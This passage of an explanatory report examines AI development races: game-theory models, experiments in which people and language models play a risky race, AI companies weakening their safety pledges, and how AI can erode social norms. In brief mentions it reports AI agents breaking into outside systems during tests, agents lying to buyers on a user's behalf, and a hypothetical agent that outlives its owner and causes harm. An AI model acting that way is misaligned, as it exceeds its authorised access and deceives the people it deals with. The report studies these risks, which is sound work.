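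A lab that speeds up considers its own possible losses but not those of its rivals, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Competition for the prize is a separate pressure to speed up. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning only by worsening its rivals' odds, so if every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change.

| Gan's scenario with three labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
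|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Delay is valuable in the model because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later AI system less dangerous. A rule that applies to all labs has to cut capability research very deeply to create this delay. Computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that halves its research share, from 50 to 25 per cent, is delayed by only about four months.

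If only one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when the limit binds all three. If all three labs must instead raise safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, with no limit on speed, they race harder, and the probability falls only to about 54 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

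Gan finds that open publication would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them equally. A lab's own research would then endanger its profits as much as the industry's research endangers the industry's profits. Real open-source releases fall far short of this because developers release models late and keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

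These numbers describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that share. The racing speed is therefore an input, and Gan uses the model to compare it with the speed the same labs would choose under a common rule.

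The split between the two motives depends on which one Gan removes first. The contest accounts for 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 per cent if Gan removes the hazard externality first. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest accounts for less than half of it when averaged over both orders. The labs still race faster than they would under a common rule in both cases.

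### Racing a rival you cannot see

The teams in Armstrong's model cannot respond to each other, but firms can often see when a rival slows down or speeds up, which changes how information affects the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that share the risk of a disaster. Both can keep to the pace of safety research because each knows that if it breaks away, the other will start racing. Whether that threat is enough depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

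One worked example in the paper falls in this middle range. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 times its starting profit if it slows down while its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the firm race. If both firms slow down, each does better than it would by racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose each firm develops models internally for some months before deploying them, and rivals see only deployed models. A firm could then race in secret during that delay. If restrained firms develop only as fast as safety research advances, and that is half of top speed, a six-month delay gives a cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of danger, mutual restraint holds only if the delay is short enough that a firm would not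 gain more from the secret lead than it would lose from the race that follows. Outside evaluators who can see internal models would shorten the time a firm can race undetected, which gives careful firms a selfish reason to let them in.

*Racing to Ruin* complicates this with a model in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is very long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither can stop in time to persuade the other to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh then add mistrust by supposing that the rival might be a firm that never stops. When trust is low, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting, so neither wants to stop first. Early stopping becomes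 stable again only when detection is faster still.

The effect of information about a rival depends on what it covers. Knowing exactly how capable a rival is can tempt a firm to cut corners in a close race, while knowing whether the rival is keeping to a limit lets the firm reward restraint and punish cheating. An inspector who checks safety practices and keeps capability scores confidential would provide more of the second kind of information, though a firm can often guess a rival's capabilities from its safety practices, or the reverse.

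### How people and language models play the race

In the experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han had paid participants compete in a race of this sort. The rewards made it tempting to cut corners. In each round, a safe choice earned 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The player who had advanced further by the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Only winners risked a setback, which would cost them everything.

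In a race of nine rounds, the average length, a player who is always unsafe has a 90 per cent risk of losing their points. Two players who are always safe tie with 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins about 110 points with a 10 per cent risk of losing them, for an expected 99. If both are unsafe in every round, each can expect about 7. When the maximum risk is only 10 per cent, two players who are always unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than two safe players get, so being unsafe is not a mistake.

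Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they made unsafe choices. Among players who were level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who started with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them. Because each choice depends on everything that happened before it, these results show an association but do not establish its cause. They fit better with recklessness spreading through retaliation or fear than with reckless people being drawn to races.

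In a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, each of which produced 60 sequences of play at the three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People also played in more varied ways than any one model. GPT-5-nano, for instance, was almost always cautious, while people ranged from cautious to reckless.

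The researchers also ran races with three to five players, in which falling behind had no consistent effect on the rate of unsafe choices. When its instructions did not describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, with unsafe choices 63 per cent of the time when it was leading and 50 per cent when it was last.

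Some of this may reflect poor understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe play was close to the human rate, but that doesn't make it a good stand-in for a human competitor, let alone a company.

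### Rival states

Unlike companies that sign a contract, governments have no court that can reliably enforce a promise to slow down, and some of them think that coming second would threaten their security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma between the United States and China, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe and respond in kind. AI makes this worse because inspectors cannot measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so each side may believe it is behind, or that it is far enough ahead to win.

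A government that fears losing the AI race has a reason to relax its rules on companies, which can speed up ordinary deployment. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If they are right, an American decision to race could prompt China to start racing too.

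Whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain two rival states is disputed. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. In one example, a rival state is about to deploy AGI, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would ruin both countries. If the first state waits, it bears the risk and gets nothing. If it deploys first, it bears the same risk but has a 90 per cent chance of the prize. The expected harm from the disaster is the same either way, so making the disaster ten times worse does not change the decision. Tan also finds that a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

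The argument for racing assumes that the rival is certain to deploy, that the danger is the same whoever goes first, and that the runner-up is left with almost nothing. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts before the race, when each side can still choose whether to join. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that this restraint is no longer possible once both sides are racing.

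The disagreement is about whether one state's restraint would change what the other does. If it would, the prospect of a worse disaster gives both states a reason to stop. Evidence that a rival has slowed down, or is willing to, is then more useful than another warning about how bad the disaster would be.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition also discourages carelessness if customers can see it. In Han and colleagues' race, a developer whose unsafe work is discovered earns nothing from sales in that round. In their example, an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 per round if nobody finds out, while a safe developer in its place would earn 1. Once the chance of discovery passes about 58 per cent, safe play earns more per round whatever the rival does, even without counting setbacks. The effect is strong only when regular sales matter, because a developer that expects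 to win an enormous prize next year has little reason to worry about losing a few months of customers.

Cars are a good example of buyers rewarding safety. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, published its first star ratings in 1997. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars, but within months a Volvo did. The Rover 100 received one star, and Rover stopped making it by the end of the year. In 2001 a Renault became the first car to earn five stars. Manufacturers could already build safer cars before the ratings, but buyers could not easily tell which cars were safer.

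Concern for its reputation does not always stop a company from rushing a product. An aircraft maker has a lot to lose from an accident, yet Boeing hurried its 737 MAX to market to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a US congressional investigation partly blamed pressure to keep to schedule and cut costs. Pilots did not know about the software that brought the aircraft down, so airlines could not have chosen a safer version.

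Liability acts directly on the seller and doesn't require buyers to be well informed. In Tan's model, a private penalty of twice the loss that the disaster causes one player removes the reason to deploy too early. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so a very large penalty may deter it no more than the threat of bankruptcy does, and courts could not collect the penalty if the catastrophe destroyed them. The alternative is to share the prize so that coming second is less bad, which Armstrong and colleagues call lowering enmity. One way to do this is a windfall clause, under which a firm promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

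How much competition encourages caution in everyday AI products depends largely on who is harmed when something goes wrong. A bank that buys a system to screen loan applications will pay for at least some of its errors, so it has reason to ask for test results and to switch to a supplier with better ones. A student who uses a chatbot to write an essay wants one that will write it without objecting, and the harm falls on the university and on classmates who wrote their own. Developers who compete for that student will make their products more reliable, but they have little commercial reason to make them harder to cheat with.

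## Do AI companies relax their safeguards when rivals press them?

Race models predict that a firm will drop a safeguard it would have kept if its rivals had kept theirs. AI companies' safety policies offer a rare chance to check this, because the companies date each version and usually explain their changes. Anthropic has left the fullest record. In 2023 it promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and in 2026 it withdrew much of that promise, partly because of its competitors.

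### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to deal with dangers that its models did not yet pose. It promised to add stricter safeguards if a model became able to, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels and promised to pause if it could not meet the level a model required. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

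Anthropic's promise on safeguards had an exception for rivals from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would then press the US government to act.

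Other early changes had no obvious link to rivals. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main safety tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level before it needed them. In May 2025 it put its third safety level, ASL-3, into effect, and the same month it stopped requiring that level to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of outside users. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it had to meet it.

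Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. These include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Stronger protections, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic would not promise to follow alone. In place of the pause, it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and to grade its own progress on those goals publicly.

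Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the matter, because more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest measures were also more than any company could take alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

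Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but nobody wants to act alone. The company argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

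Anthropic acknowledges in the same text that "this situation has not yet arisen", meaning that no careless rival had overtaken it. The case is therefore evidence of what the company feared, not of losses it had suffered.

### The promises that remain

Version 3.0 has an appendix of three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams.

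| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

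None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and only some are careful, which is when the race models predict the most danger. Delay also depends on "clear" or "strong" evidence about what rivals are doing, and rivals keep most of that secret.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled danger and might have pushed governments to act, whereas a report calling the risk unacceptable would attract less attention if the company carried on. They also fear that companies with policies modelled on Anthropic's will weaken those policies without publishing comparable reports. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

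They nevertheless came to prefer the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception for rivals had always made the promise conditional. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection. Their view is reasonable if the old promise was empty, but that is hard to know because the company never had to keep it.

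Anthropic has since made changes in both directions. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it, but does not commit it to doing so. Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. However, Version 3.4 narrowed access to the complete reports from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

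### Pledges at other companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published an AI Safety Index of nine companies in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

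The institute has long called for drastic action on AI, and its panel included prominent researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. A different panel might have given higher grades. The three companies that failed were among the four that did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to add safety controls. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare a company's old and new policies.

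That comparison shows what changed but usually not why, though OpenAI put the reason in its policy. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

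Companies can also fail to keep a promise without rewriting it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies that had made voluntary pledges to the Biden administration, the first seven in July 2023. They turned the eight pledges into 30 indicators and scored each company on what it had published. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

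Wang and colleagues used only public disclosures, so a company that guarded its model weights well without disclosing it would score zero. This matters most for security, where companies have good reason to keep their defences private. The scores also cover a single point in time, so they cannot show whether companies did less as competition grew. Still, the scores show that outsiders could not confirm that companies had kept many of their pledges, and a rival deciding whether to keep its own would face the same difficulty.

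### The White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down and blamed a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" for making AI's risks worse. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and eventually with China.

About two weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. An internal team and then an independent auditor from outside the company should check that this monitoring works.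 An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed that their models should not break into other systems, after several companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had entered outside systems during tests.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, extra safety work without a speed limit lowers the risk much less than a common limit does. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

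Outside audits could show rivals whether a company is keeping to the accord, but the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals would learn the results only if the company shared them. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that monitoring alone would work even if companies shared the results. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank examiners, and Karpf replies that banks listen to examiners because the government can impose serious penalties.

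### The argument about China

Opponents of binding rules in the United States often argue that rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so the country would lose its lead and the world would be no safer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei uses part of the opponents' argument against a complete pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he does not extend it to regulation.

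The argument assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies tested each new model for six more months before releasing it, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

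Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would shrink the United States' lead, though, according to ChinaTalk, probably not eliminate it. Competition with China is therefore a stronger argument against rules that slow development than against rules that require tests before release, such as the approval requirement in Senator Schiff's bill. These estimates are uncertain because nobody has seen how Chinese companies would respond to a long American delay.

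A lead of a few months would still be too short for some purposes. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would probably require an agreement with China, which on this view makes China a reason to negotiate rather than to avoid rules.

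### When companies copy good practice

Rivals have also copied each other's safeguards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies when they began to require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This legal duty still applies if a company changes its mind, though it does not guarantee a strict plan.

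In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks AI companies come to imitate each other's responsible practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but the spread of outside evaluators fits it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment.

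In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that even the best current safeguards are inadequate. He also reports that evaluators have received less access than employees have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The safety practices that spread most easily have tended to be those that do little to weaken a company's competitive position, such as publishing a policy or hosting an outside evaluator, neither of which need delay a product.

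On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also asked for a law that would require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models in this kind of research.

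Lifland reports that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The gain is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during those six weeks. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by a median of about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

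OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want AI developers to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security. The company said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals met comparable standards.

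OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people lacks the details that would make it work between competitors who distrust each other. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it does not set the first limit or specify who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted.

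These delays are still evidence against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no firm ever holds back alone. But the evidence comes almost entirely from the companies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

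### Rivalry and other causes

Companies have reasons to loosen a safety policy that are unrelated to rivals. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should treat their first safety policies like early versions of a product, publishing them while still vague and revising them as they learned. He later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so he is not neutral, but he made the argument more than a year before that version appeared. Anthropic's longer testing interval fits his explanation well.

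Karpf puts more weight on money. He notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but did not postpone Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Even a company with no rivals could save money by doing fewer tests. Some of the measures Anthropic dropped may also have been impossible for any company, as RAND's assessment of its highest security standard suggests.

The wording of the policies is some evidence that rivalry mattered as well. Both Anthropic and OpenAI included a clause about what competitors do, which a company that was only learning from experience would not need. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, asked the US government to support work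 on tools for slowing the whole industry together. But companies and their staff have a reason to blame rivals, because competition is a better excuse for relaxing safeguards than cost.

Statements to investors are stronger evidence, because a company can face legal action over a false one. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic warned in its share sale prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. This is direct evidence that Anthropic expects safeguards to set it back against competitors, but it does not show how much that expectation contributed to the change in February.

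Competition has had a clearer effect on what outsiders can see. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Readers therefore could not judge that evidence for themselves.

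Companies' reactions to a law that bound all of them would help show whether they relax safeguards because of rivals or to save money. A company responding only to rivals should welcome strict rules for all, while one trying to save money should resist them. Amodei's request for legislation fits the first motive, though a company near the front may also gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead could provide another test, because rivals could not be the reason if it took a clear lead and still hurried. For now, Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead, and the promise ends as soon as it no longer believes so.

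## How do social norms break down, and how could AI hasten it?

Social norms last only as long as people hold certain beliefs about each other. A new technology can end a norm by changing those beliefs, without persuading anyone that the norm was wrong. The change can be harder to see than a weakened safety policy at an AI company, because companies date and publish their policies, whereas norms leave no such record.

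### Beliefs about other people

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes two beliefs behind a norm. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough others follow the rule. Normative expectations are beliefs that enough others think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. People's preference for following the rule is conditional, meaning that they would rather follow it as long as they hold both beliefs, and may drop it otherwise. How many people are "enough" varies by person and by rule.

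Suppose every student on a course thinks it wrong to hand in machine-written essays. A few do it anyway, and others hear about it. Some students were willing to write their own essays only if they believed most people did, and when they stop believing that, they start using chatbots too. Nobody seems to get into trouble, and students begin to doubt that their classmates mind. A survey of their private moral views would have found no change at any stage. Bicchieri predicts that people will do what they think the group expects when it differs from their own view of what is right. She reports that even beliefs about honesty, which people typically acquire in childhood, tend to be uncorrelated with what they do.

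People are also often wrong about what others think. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where each member of a group dislikes a rule but follows it because they mistake everyone else's obedience for approval. Bicchieri uses the idea to explain why unpopular norms survive. Undisclosed AI use could produce the opposite error, where people abandon a rule that most of them value because each thinks the others have already abandoned it. For example, students can now take a classmate's fluent essay as evidence of cheating even if she wrote every word.

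Bicchieri's account fits some rules better than others. She sets aside moral norms, such as the rule against harming people for no reason, which most people keep whatever others do. If nobody else pays their dues, that is a reasonable excuse for not paying, but nobody is excused for killing a prisoner because others do it. Honesty in coursework probably falls somewhere in between. Kelly and Davis (2017), in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, propose a rival account based on the mental mechanisms with which people learn norms and pass them on. If those mechanisms attach people to a rule for its own sake, they should be more likely to keep following it when they learn that others break it than Bicchieri's account implies.

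### One student in a hundred

People differ in how many others must do something before they will do it too. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number a person's threshold and uses these thresholds to work out how far a behaviour will spread. His main example is a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested. The same model applies to students deciding whether to cheat on coursework.

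Suppose a course has 100 students and forbids undisclosed use of AI in essays. Each student will break the rule once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one student at each. The student with threshold 0 breaks the rule whatever the others do. That is enough for the student with threshold 1 to join, then the student with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are breaking the rule.

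If the student with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first student would still use AI, but nobody would be willing to be the second, and the spread would stop at one. A lecturer comparing the two courses might conclude that the first had attracted dishonest students, although 99 of the 100 students are the same in both. Granovetter's main warning is against inferring what a group's members are like from what the group does.

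The jump doesn't depend on such neatly spaced thresholds. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By his method, AI use stops spreading at about four students if the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds vary) is 12, but reaches all 100 if it is 13.

Rioters can see who has joined, but students mostly have to guess who has used a chatbot, and a wrong guess can be enough to make cheating spread. In the course where the spread stopped at one student, if a rumour convinces everyone that two students are using AI, the two students with a threshold of 2 join the one already using it. Three users are enough for the student with a threshold of 3, and the spread runs to 100. The model is too simple to forecast what a real class will do, since students watch their friends more than the whole course and may stop after trying AI once.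 But it explains how two similar universities could have very different amounts of cheating.

### How large a minority can tip a group?

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point in real groups. They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for the same pictured face. The pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group quickly settled on one name. The researchers then had a few confederates join each group and keep pushing a different name.

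In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In all five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the other members switched. In one matched pair of groups, the new name took over only in the group with one more confederate.

Centola and colleagues do not regard the 25 per cent tipping point as universal, and earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. The figure is an especially poor guide to cheating because the experiment tested what Bicchieri calls a convention, in which people used the same name for a face simply because they wanted to match each other. With coursework, the temptation to cheat might let a smaller minority tip the group, but disapproval of cheating might mean that it takes a larger one. The confederates also confronted a new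 partner in every round, while a student who quietly uses a chatbot confronts nobody. The experiment is better evidence that established behaviour can change abruptly than that it changes at any particular point.

### Where AI comes in

AI makes some norms easier to violate. A student who wanted somebody else to write an essay once had to find that person and usually pay them. In Granovetter's model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must break a norm before that person will, and a free chatbot lowers thresholds. Suppose a course has 100 students: one with a threshold of 0, two with a threshold of 2, and one at each threshold from 3 to 99. Only the first student uses AI, because nobody has a threshold of 1. If the chatbot lowers every threshold above 0 by one, two students follow the first, and the spread continues until all 100 use AI.

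AI also makes violations harder to detect, which reduces the risk of punishment. When nobody gets caught, onlookers never see anyone object, so they have less reason to think that others care about the rule. Slow detection has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often find delayed punishment hard to understand, which makes it ineffective. So when a university takes a term to decide whether an essay was machine-written, its decision does little to teach other students the rule.

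Delegating to AI agents makes people less directly involved in what is done for them. A seller who tells an agent to get the best price doesn't have to lie to the buyer personally if the agent does it, and experiments on cheating suggest that people ask for more dishonesty when they can give a machine a broad goal. Delegation may also affect how people treat the other party. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. It describes an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot, and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were bots.

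AI can create situations that no settled norm covers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies, and then harms someone, leaving it unclear whom to blame. The paper treats norms as tools that societies develop to live together, and predicts that AI agents will require many new ones in a short time. More ordinary questions are already common, such as whether it is cheating to have a chatbot outline an essay or write a condolence letter. Without a shared answer, people have to go by what they think others do, so an early impression that everyone uses chatbots for these tasks can make it the norm.

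Finally, people may break a norm because they fear falling behind. If a course gives a fixed number of top marks, a student who writes without AI loses out when others use it, even if she still thinks nobody should. Firms face the same competitive pressure, but they can publish a policy or negotiate with rivals, while individuals can't.

### Why speed matters in itself

People might adapt to any of these changes if they came slowly. Rapid change may also weaken cooperation by itself. People who deal with each other repeatedly cooperate partly because they expect to deal with each other again, and rapid change makes that less certain.

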